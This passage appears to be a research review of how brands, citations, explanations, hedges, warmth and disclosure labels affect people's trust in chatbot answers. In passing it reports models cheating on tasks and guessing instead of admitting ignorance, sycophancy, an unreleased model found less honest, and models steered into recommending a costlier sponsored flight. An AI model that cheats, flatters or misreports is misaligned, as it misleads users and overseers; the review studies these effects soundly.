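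Participants who were sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the "AI nurse" as more competent, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.18), so scepticism accounts for only about 3% of the variation in those ratings. Ratings of ChatGPT did not show this pattern.

Landrum and colleagues measured opinions about what somebody else should do. Because they included no wrong advice, their results cannot show whether any of the three names helps people tell good advice from bad.

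### Country of origin

A cleaner test of brand would show people the same answers under the names of real AI companies. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar experiment with AI models as the judges, in which false company labels changed the models' preferences considerably. For example, Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51%. This is a reason for caution about rankings in which AI models judge labelled answers, but it isn't evidence about people.

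Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst ran such an experiment with people and invented companies in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds. Half of the debates were about government surveillance, and half were about whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers introduced the chatbot either as DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

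Before the debate, participants had less trust in the benevolence and integrity of the chatbot labelled as Chinese, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but considered it just as competent. After the debate, average agreement with the chatbot's side had risen from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Participants had noticed the label, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who could not recall the chatbot's name and country afterwards.

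The label therefore changed an attitude but had no detectable effect on how far people were persuaded. However, both companies were new, so the result doesn't show how years of experience with Google or OpenAI would affect people's responses. The debates also had no right answers, so being persuaded doesn't count as either overreliance or appropriate reliance.

Some users in China choose between Chinese and American AI based on where their data would go. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, a user of the Chinese chatbot Doubao says that a Chinese citizen can seek legal protection at home but would not know whom to call if data leaked to the United States. A graduate student uses the Chinese model DeepSeek so that her information stays in the country, but switches to ChatGPT when she wants to complain about her university, because then "the Chinese government won't know what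 I said".

The student wants to know who can read her messages, not which model makes fewer mistakes, and a company's home country is quite a good cue for that. Respondents to a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First had similar concerns. The Next Web reports that more than three-quarters of them thought it important to keep their data in their own country, and that people who rate Chinese AI highly may still not want to give it their data.

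Users' feelings about their own country's institutions may also affect their trust in AI models. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Those with more trust in institutions also had more affective trust, or trust based on feeling, in domestic models. The domestic advantage was weaker among users with less institutional trust. This fits the idea that trust passes from institutions to software, but one survey can't show that it does, and the German study tested for a comparable pattern within a single university and found none.

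### Advertising as a sign of motive

A brand can also suggest what a company wants from its users. A sponsored answer is fairly direct evidence of a profit motive, and so a reason to doubt the company's benevolence. To measure how much users mind, Zou had them choose between hypothetical subscription plans. On average, they would have paid $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers, which was more than to keep their conversations out of training ($2.97) but less than to stop human reviewers from reading them ($11.20).

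People valued the two privacy features more when the task was sensitive, but they didn't place more value on avoiding advertisements. This is odd, because a sponsored recommendation for a painkiller could do more harm than one for a frying pan. Perhaps people see advertisements as an annoyance and don't consider that they could affect the quality of the advice.

People may not react to a commercial motive even when it is visible. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers inserted personalised advertisements into a chatbot's answers. Afterwards, 22 participants said the advertisements had reduced their trust, and 39 named biased sponsored answers as a drawback. But participants mostly began to view the advertisements negatively only once the questionnaire asked about them, and the paper suggests that the advertisements may not have reduced trust overall. In terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment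 Model, the cue was available, but many people may have failed to detect it or given it little weight.

Users may trust a recommendation because of the company that made the model, even though the company that deployed it is the one with a motive to influence the recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the deployer's instructions gently steered 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. A traveller who trusted that recommendation because the booking site used a respected company's model could have paid about double.

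*Just Ask for a Table* also tested whether four short additions to the user's request could counteract the steering. The most effective cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. Travellers would have to suspect the recommendation before they tried this, and they have less reason to be suspicious when they trust the brand.

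### How informative a brand is

A brand is a relevant cue to a model's quality only if models under that brand resemble each other more than they resemble competitors' models. There is reason to expect some resemblance, since one company's models share staff, training methods and policies. A famous company also has more reputation to lose if its chatbot gives bad advice, but this encourages it to prevent errors only if customers notice them.

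But models with the same name can also differ. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, was less honest in tests than its predecessor. How much such differences weaken a brand as a cue depends on how much one company's models differ from another's. In an invented example, a tester measures how often four models from two companies cheat on tasks and how often, when they can't answer a question correctly, they guess instead of admitting that they don't know.

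| Invented model | Guesses when it cannot answer correctly | Cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, large model | 60% | 2% |
| Company A, small model | 50% | 6% |
| Company B, large model | 10% | 10% |
| Company B, small model | 20% | 50% |

Company B's name is a useful cue to how often a model guesses, because both of its models guess far less than Company A's. It is much less useful for predicting cheating, because the cheating rates of Company B's two models differ by 40 percentage points. A user who knew only that a model came from Company B, and estimated its cheating rate as the midpoint of the two, would be off by 20 points for either model.

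A general impression of a brand can also mislead, because models may rank differently on different measures. Company A's large model guesses the most of any model in the table but cheats the least. Someone who concluded from the cheating results that Company A's models are honest would not expect this one to guess so often.

Guessing rates of this kind are also easy to misread, because they leave out the questions that a model answers correctly. A model that knows the answers to 80 out of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on half of the rest gives 90 answers, of which 10 (11%) are wrong. A model that knows only 40 and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the rest gives 52 answers, of which 12 (23%) are wrong. The second model is much less likely to guess when it doesn't know, but users have more reason to doubt its answers.

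A user's opinion of a brand may also be out of date. People form these opinions over several generations of models, and a deployer may keep using an older model.

A deployer's name can cover an even wider range of models. Users of the German university's chatbot could switch from GPT-4o to other OpenAI models or to several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The university's logo stayed the same whichever model they used. Of the 116 people who used both systems, 41% had switched models at some point.

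The man with the bad back can reasonably use the pharmacy's name on the help window to judge who is responsible for the service and which country's laws protect his data. He might learn something about the general standard of the provider's models from its name, if he can find it, but he would learn more from the model's exact name and version, because he could look for tests of that model. Those tests still wouldn't be enough unless they measured how often the model is right about drug interactions.

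## Citations, explanations, confidence and warmth in AI answers

The cues inside an answer can change from one answer to the next, unlike the pharmacy's name on the help window. The chatbot might reply to the man with the bad back: "Great question! Guidelines say that ibuprofen is usually fine with your tablet [1], because a short course rarely affects blood pressure. I hope your back feels better soon!" This reply contains a citation, an explanation, a hedge ("usually") and a lot of warmth.

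Some studies of these cues measured only trust, but others recorded separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

### Citations

A citation lets readers open the source and check whether it supports the chatbot's claim. But if they take the link itself as proof, any link can gain their trust, even an irrelevant one.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how the presence of citations and their relevance each affect trust. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website, read short answers from ChatGPT, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number showed its web address. Some participants got relevant addresses, and others got addresses the website had picked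 at random from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. To find even the relevant citations, the researchers searched the web for pages that matched each finished answer and attached the top results, so those pages were not the answers' sources.

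After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, a relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points and a random one by 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the 0.13-point increase could be due to chance, given how widely the ratings varied.

It is also unclear how the random citations could have had a smaller effect. They looked exactly like the relevant ones until someone moved the mouse over them, and participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. If the other nine-tenths were unaffected, the checked answers would have had to lose nearly three points to pull the average down as far as it fell. In fact, checked answers with random citations still scored 7.55. Some of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the two groups of participants. (The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from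 ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.)

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This fits the view of trust as "anti-monitoring", but it doesn't show that checking lowers trust. The low trust may have come first, since someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to check its source. A vague or odd answer could cause both the doubt and the check. Or checking may have lowered trust because the web address looked irrelevant. Participants rated each answer only once, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings which explanation is right. Ding and colleagues also found no significant change in trust over the next few answers after a check. A better test would display the web addresses automatically to a random half of participants and compare the two groups' ratings.

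Checking need not be a sign of distrust. A nurse compares every blood bag with the patient's wristband, regardless of how much she trusts the blood bank. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the assumption that people check less as they trust more, and points out that chatbot users can cross-check a fact quickly, which is often impossible in other settings.

In everyday use, chatbots often appeal to a source without providing one. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges from 2023 to 2025 in which a chatbot made a checkable claim and the user replied. The chatbot invoked research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of them but gave a web address in only 1.33%. The reply about ibuprofen does the same with "guidelines say", which gives the man no source to open. The software that counted these appeals sometimes included other phrases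 by mistake, and correcting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21%. The saved conversations may also be missing some links that users could see at the time, so the 1.33% may be too low.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation could help a reader spot a mistake because it offers more claims to check. It could also simply make the answer more convincing. Kim and colleagues ran two studies that recorded how people responded to right and wrong answers.

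In the first, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine. The researchers then asked them to try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of the 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. The follow-up prompts raised participants' confidence more often than they corrected wrong answers, though the study was too small to show how common this is.

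The second study was an experiment in which 308 American adults answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictitious model, also called Theta, that was right half the time. Theta gave its answer alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
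| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, reducing both underreliance and overreliance.

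Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the model is. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with both sources and an explanation. If people responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would answer 69.2% correctly with sources alone and 74.2% with both. The explanation would then raise accuracy without improving people's judgement, as the reassuring badge did in the earlier example.

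Most participants benefited less from the sources than they could have, since 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% of the time for people who had links but didn't click and 19.5% for people without links. Part of this difference may exist because more careful participants were more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, yet people who clicked still answered incorrectly in most of these cases, and they would presumably have done worse with broken or irrelevant links.

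Explanations can also help users notice a wrong answer if they contain a contradiction. In one response, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make the share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

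In this experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves and none of the explanations for right answers did, so a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, where half of the inconsistent responses were right, people's distrust of inconsistency also led them to reject right answers.

### Displayed reasoning

The reasoning that some chatbots display may not reflect how they reached an answer, but it could still help readers find mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so most could follow an explanation but not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct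 judgement.

Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it (closer to what the largest companies display), an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
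| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing participants the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. These participants judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments for and against. The results are more favorable to full reasoning than the paper's conclusion, which is that displayed reasoning is "persuasive but not informative" and that only arguments for and against really help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

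Neither result is secure, because each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgements, and a difference between two groups of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The benefit of seeing both sides was about seven points in each direction, well within that range. The idea is promising but needs a larger trial.

Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. They also rated the one-sided arguments as the best guide to how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards.

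*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) also reports a larger effect on agreement than on judgement. In one phase of the experiment, participants had a measure called "personality fit", and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Agreement with the AI rose from 77.3% without reasoning to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, although seeing the reasoning could have reminded participants of what the AI had left out.

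The extra length made no significant difference. This is surprising because people generally prefer longer, more detailed explanations, according to psychological research reviewed by Kim and colleagues. They suggest that this preference helps explain why chatbots explain their answers by default. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, so models learn to write explanations that people like. A fluent, detailed explanation is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, because models give one with nearly every answer.

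### Expressed confidence

Hedges such as "probably" could be among the most useful cues, because a model can attach them to some answers and not others. They help only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it calls 80% certain are right. Xiong and colleagues found that older models often overstated their confidence when asked for it, particularly on tasks that need specialised knowledge, as a question about drug interactions does.

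A model may also have useful information about its own uncertainty that its wording doesn't convey. For example, it might give "safe" a probability of 55% and "unsafe" 45%, then write the same assured paragraph it would have written at 99%. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' standard explanations. The readers' confidence was much less well calibrated than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

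Designers can tell readers how sure a model is with numbers, graphics or words, as *U-Lens* (2026) notes. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied more on models that seemed more confident, and in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy. Reliability matters because people who go by a model's tone will accept its wrong answers when it sounds sure.

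How an AI marks uncertainty also matters, and more detail isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which AI answers had uncertainty marked word by word, on the individual relationships stated in an answer, or on the answer as a whole. Word-by-word marks made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors. The other two kinds made people less confident in their own final answers. Marks on individual relationships also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the AI had already done the checking.

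Hedges seem to affect how users respond in ordinary conversations only slightly. Biswas and Lin compared how often users accepted an answer, asked for support ("what is your source?") or disputed it. When the answer contained a hedge, requests for support were 10% more common relative to acceptance, and disputes were 4% more common. In technical conversations, hedges went with slightly more requests for support and fewer disputes, so they may have led users to ask questions rather than disagree. The transcripts don't show whether the answers were right or whether users looked something up elsewhere.

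A hedge can also make a chatbot seem thoughtful. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, list "maybe" among the cues that make a chatbot seem human, along with "I" and "please". They point out that such words can imply a state of mind the model doesn't have. If "usually" in the reply about ibuprofen is a habit of style, the man can't learn from it how likely he is to be an exception.

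### Warmth

Warmth can be useful in its own right. Xiao and colleagues argue that research on human-like chatbots focuses too much on risks, and they cite benefits such as more empathetic online medical consultations. They want designers to match a system's human-likeness to its competence. If every company did this, users could reasonably choose between chatbots by how friendly they are, but a company can cheaply make a bad model friendly.

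*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how a chatbot's warmth affected 199 people. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, with help from either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot gave the neutral one's answers, rewritten to open with "Amazing question!", include emojis and emotional words, and end with an offer to explore the topic further. Both chatbots were wrong on three of the six questions. Participants could search the web or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

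People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Yazan and colleagues report a regression coefficient of 0.72 (p = 0.030), so warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing. For an otherwise average participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong, their statistical model implies that warmth raised agreement with wrong answers from about 35% to 53%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from an 8% increase in the odds to an almost fourfold increase.

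Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the coefficient for right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = 0.057) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong.

Warmth didn't significantly reduce participants' accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is possible because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. The chatbots also differed only modestly in warmth, which participants rated at 4.78 out of 7 for the neutral chatbot and 5.66 for the warm one.

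Only seven people mentioned warmth when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw it as a negative. Most people may have been unaware of its influence, although the researchers didn't ask about warmth directly. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a video that presented language models as companions had no such effect on agreement. A friendly tone in the answer may influence people more than a friendly description of the technology.

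### Who checks, and whether a second AI helps

The browser records from Yazan and colleagues' experiment show that people differed greatly in how much they checked the chatbot's answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages on all six questions, and 63 never opened any. Neither the chatbot's correctness nor its warmth had a detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere.

One reason is that the answers contained few clues to their accuracy. The researchers had edited right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, and both kinds included working links. Participants knew little about most of the topics, so they had no particular reason to suspect a wrong answer. That left them with their existing habits and opinions. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages, though they reported their trust only after the task. *Critical or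 Compliant?* (2025) cites similar evidence that people's attitudes to AI are a better predictor than demographic characteristics of whether they detect errors.

People were also more likely to search the web when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. This belief helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" was more useful. People who knew these terms didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

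People probably check less in everyday life than they did in the experiment, where participants had a web-search button on every page and knew that the extension was recording their visits. The experiment may also understate how much the answer matters. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of exchanges. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had a rate of 71% or more, so scepticism was concentrated there too. But differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so the particular answer and question could still matter a good deal.

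Being able to check an AI's answer doesn't guarantee a more accurate result. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues in which people answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Those with an AI's help consulted them less and answered less accurately than those without it. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, participants who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate than others. Many said they looked for agreement between sources, and a single page that agreed with the chatbot may have satisfied them.

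Participants who consulted a second AI, such as another chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine, answered more accurately, so Yazan and colleagues suggest this as a way to check answers. The evidence for this advice is weaker than it first seems, because the benefit appeared only in comparisons between people. Participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted other AIs more than they usually did. People who use several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task.

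Using a second AI was also significantly associated with accuracy only when the first chatbot was right. A second AI that agrees can reassure someone who would otherwise have rejected a right answer. It is less useful when both chatbots make the same mistake. The researchers had chosen questions that chatbots tend to get wrong because the available web sources conflict or are easy to misread. If two chatbots draw on the same misleading page about ibuprofen, their agreement is very little evidence that the answer is right.

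### Flattery and agreement

The warm chatbot flattered users ("Amazing question!") but also used emojis and emotional language, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from flattery. A model can also flatter users by agreeing with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be warm and satisfying can make them more sycophantic and less accurate.

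Agreement is informative when it comes from someone with an independent opinion. Suppose a user's hunches on yes-or-no questions are right 60% of the time, and a chatbot that ignores those hunches is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the user is right in 86% of the cases where the chatbot agrees with her. If the chatbot always agrees with her, she is still right only 60% of the time when it agrees. If it automatically agrees on half of the questions and answers the rest independently, she is right in 69% of the cases where it agrees. All three chatbots could express agreement in the same words, so she can't tell from a single reply how much more confident it should make her.

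There is only indirect evidence of how a chatbot's agreement with a user affects trust. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers to political questions more than answers to other questions. The researchers suggest that participants had phrased the political questions to fit their existing views and then got answers that confirmed them. They based this explanation on reading the questions and answers, and the experiment didn't vary whether the chatbot agreed. A direct test would give people the same right and wrong answers, with the chatbot agreeing with some participants' stated opinions and contradicting others'. The man can avoid giving the chatbot an opinion to agree with by asking whether ibuprofen is safe with his tablet, rather than saying he assumes it is.

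### Which cues separate right answers from wrong ones

The experiments used different questions and models, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The cues still seem to fall into a rough order, from those that help people tell right answers from wrong ones to those that mainly make people accept more of both. The table shows the change in acceptance compared with the same kind of answer without the cue, in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

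| Cue | Right answers | Wrong answers | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to accurate sources | +6 | −10 | Kim and colleagues |
| Arguments for and against | +7 | −7 | Palod and colleagues |
| Summary of reasoning | +6 | −3 | Palod and colleagues |
| Full reasoning | +15 | 0 | Palod and colleagues |
| Explanation | +11 | +5 | Kim and colleagues |
| Argument for the answer | +14 | +4 | Palod and colleagues |
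| Warm tone | odds about doubled | odds about doubled | Yazan and colleagues |

Links to accurate sources rank first because, in a fairly large experiment, they made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. Contradictions also rank near the top, provided that models contradict themselves mostly when they are wrong. Arguments for and against an answer come next, on much thinner evidence, and the two rows on displayed reasoning are equally uncertain.

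One-sided explanations rank lower because they made both right and wrong answers more convincing. The effect was larger for right answers in both experiments, so these explanations may be somewhat informative, but neither experiment clearly establishes that difference. Warmth ranks last, and flattery probably belongs beside it, although none of these studies tested flattery separately.

Hedges could be the best cue for users if a well-calibrated model hedged only when it was unsure, because users would see them without opening anything. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, however, people shown word-by-word uncertainty marks accepted more answers and were no better at finding the errors.

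How much a citation helps depends on what the reader does with it. The man with the bad back may learn something if he opens the link and the page discusses taking ibuprofen with his type of tablet. If he only notices the link, he has no better reason to believe the answer than Ding and colleagues' participants had when the citation number linked to a page about someone else's question.

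## Disclosure labels, warnings and accuracy scores

A company can also put statements of its own around a chatbot's answers, and a government can require some of them. The pharmacy's help window might show the man with the bad back any of these:

- Origin: "You are chatting with an AI assistant."
- Warning: "This assistant can make mistakes."
- Quality: "In tests, this assistant answered 93 out of 100 questions about drug interactions correctly."

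People often describe origin labels, warnings and accuracy scores as transparency, but users learn different things from each. Someone using a pharmacy's help window learns from the origin label that no pharmacist typed the reply, and from the warning that some replies are wrong, but not how many. The accuracy score could help them decide whether to use the help window at all or wait until Monday to ask a pharmacist.

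### AI-origin labels

Supporters of AI labels hope that people will read a text more critically if they know a machine wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,601 American adults. Participants rated their support for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and then read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of it. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no label.

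In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, the messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but it did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the message's effect by an estimated 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). A reduction of more than about a fifth of the effect would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data.

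The label did inform people, since without one, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. But participants who knew that an AI was the author rated the message as no less accurate, so in this experiment the label lowered neither trust nor persuasion. The word "expert" in the label may have helped the AI's reputation, and a label without it might have lowered trust.

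AI labels lowered trust in a study of health information by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025). They showed 142 people answers to health questions. Professionals had written some of the answers and a language model had written the others, but each was labelled as the work of a professional or an AI regardless of who wrote it. Participants trusted the model's answers more than the professionals', but they trusted answers labelled as AI less than those labelled as professional. A laboratory study with 40 people had similar results.

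Every answer carried a label, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer AI text before they learn its source. It varied the author, the label and the type of question, but not the accuracy of the information, so lower trust might have protected participants from errors or put them off good advice.

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) varied both the quality of the text and its label. In January 2026, 505 Americans each rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as one arguing that being scared of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, but each group of participants saw a different label.

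| Label | Logic of the flawed comments (1 to 5) | Trust in the commenter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

The label made little difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84. Participants who thought an AI had written the comments therefore rated sound ones about 1.3 points higher than flawed ones, compared with only about half a point for those who thought a person had written them. The human label made people less critical than they were without a label, while the AI label did not make them more critical. Participants who saw the human label also finished the study about three minutes sooner.

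This could be a problem for laws that require labels on AI text. If most AI text is labeled, readers may assume that a person wrote any unlabeled text and read it less critically. The participants who saw no labels were as critical as those who saw the AI label, but they had no reason to think that a missing label meant anything. They had also just read an introduction to logical fallacies, so they were probably more alert than someone reading comments at home.

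### Lower trust with the same persuasion

An AI label can lower people's opinion of a text without making it less persuasive. In a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, an AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but didn't change readers' support for the policy. Similarly, in the debate experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, the Chinese label lowered trust in the chatbot but not its persuasiveness.

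One explanation is that an argument can persuade people who distrust its author. If a tobacco company points out in a leaflet that a proposed tax would cost low earners the most, a reader can distrust the company and still be convinced, because she can think the point through herself. Distrust should matter more when she has to take the author's word for something, such as a figure from the company's own research. Gallegos and colleagues studied policy arguments, which readers can partly assess. The man with the bad back can't work out for himself whether ibuprofen affects his tablets, so an origin label might influence him more than it influenced their participants, but their experiment doesn't test this.

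Another explanation is that people can be influenced by how a conversation makes them feel, which a label may not change. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout, and its wording depended on the group:

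- no banner at all
- a statement that the chatbot was AI, not human
- a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong
- the same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust. But compared with participants who saw no warning, those who saw one were about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that feeling understood and cared for may be what influences people. They also suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them.

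The contrast between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title implies. The warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and reduced participants' belief that they were in the right by not much less (0.08 and 0.09). With effects this small, one can easily reach statistical significance while the other just misses it. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and their data don't rule out an effect of that size on participants' belief that they were right. It is safer to conclude that the warnings had a small effect on trust and at most a small effect on what people believed about their own behaviour.

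### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial.

Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and they must tell people when using systems to recognise emotions or to categorise people by biometric data. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

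When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 50 would start to apply, but it has since amended parts of the Act's timetable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) groups Article 50 with measures that aim to change how users respond to AI rather than make the AI more accurate.

The pharmacy could meet its Article 50 duty to the man using the help window with the first of the three statements, "You are chatting with an AI assistant." The article doesn't require an accuracy score or a warning about mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues' plain AI label was almost the same statement, and it changed neither trust nor behaviour. The rule may still be useful, because people may want to know whether they are talking to a person for reasons unrelated to accuracy, but it gives little reason to expect fewer people to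 follow wrong advice.

### Warnings about mistakes

Many chatbots display a permanent notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three deliberately ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an argument, supposedly from ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had rejected. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

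The students followed so little of the advice that a warning could hardly have made them follow much less. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from a halving of the odds of changing a diagnosis to an increase of two and a half times. Because the cases were ambiguous, a change of diagnosis wasn't clearly right or wrong, so the trial can't show whether the warning improved anyone's judgement.

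In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a more specific disclaimer on 508 German adults in October 2023. Participants read a chat in which a fictitious chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. This disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set as meaningful. Participants' ratings were far more closely related to their existing attitude to chatbots than to the disclaimer.

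Perhaps few participants absorbed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a recall question about what they had read about the chatbot's sources. But the effects were still not significant when the researchers excluded these people. The chatbot's information was also correct, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have made people doubt accurate answers.

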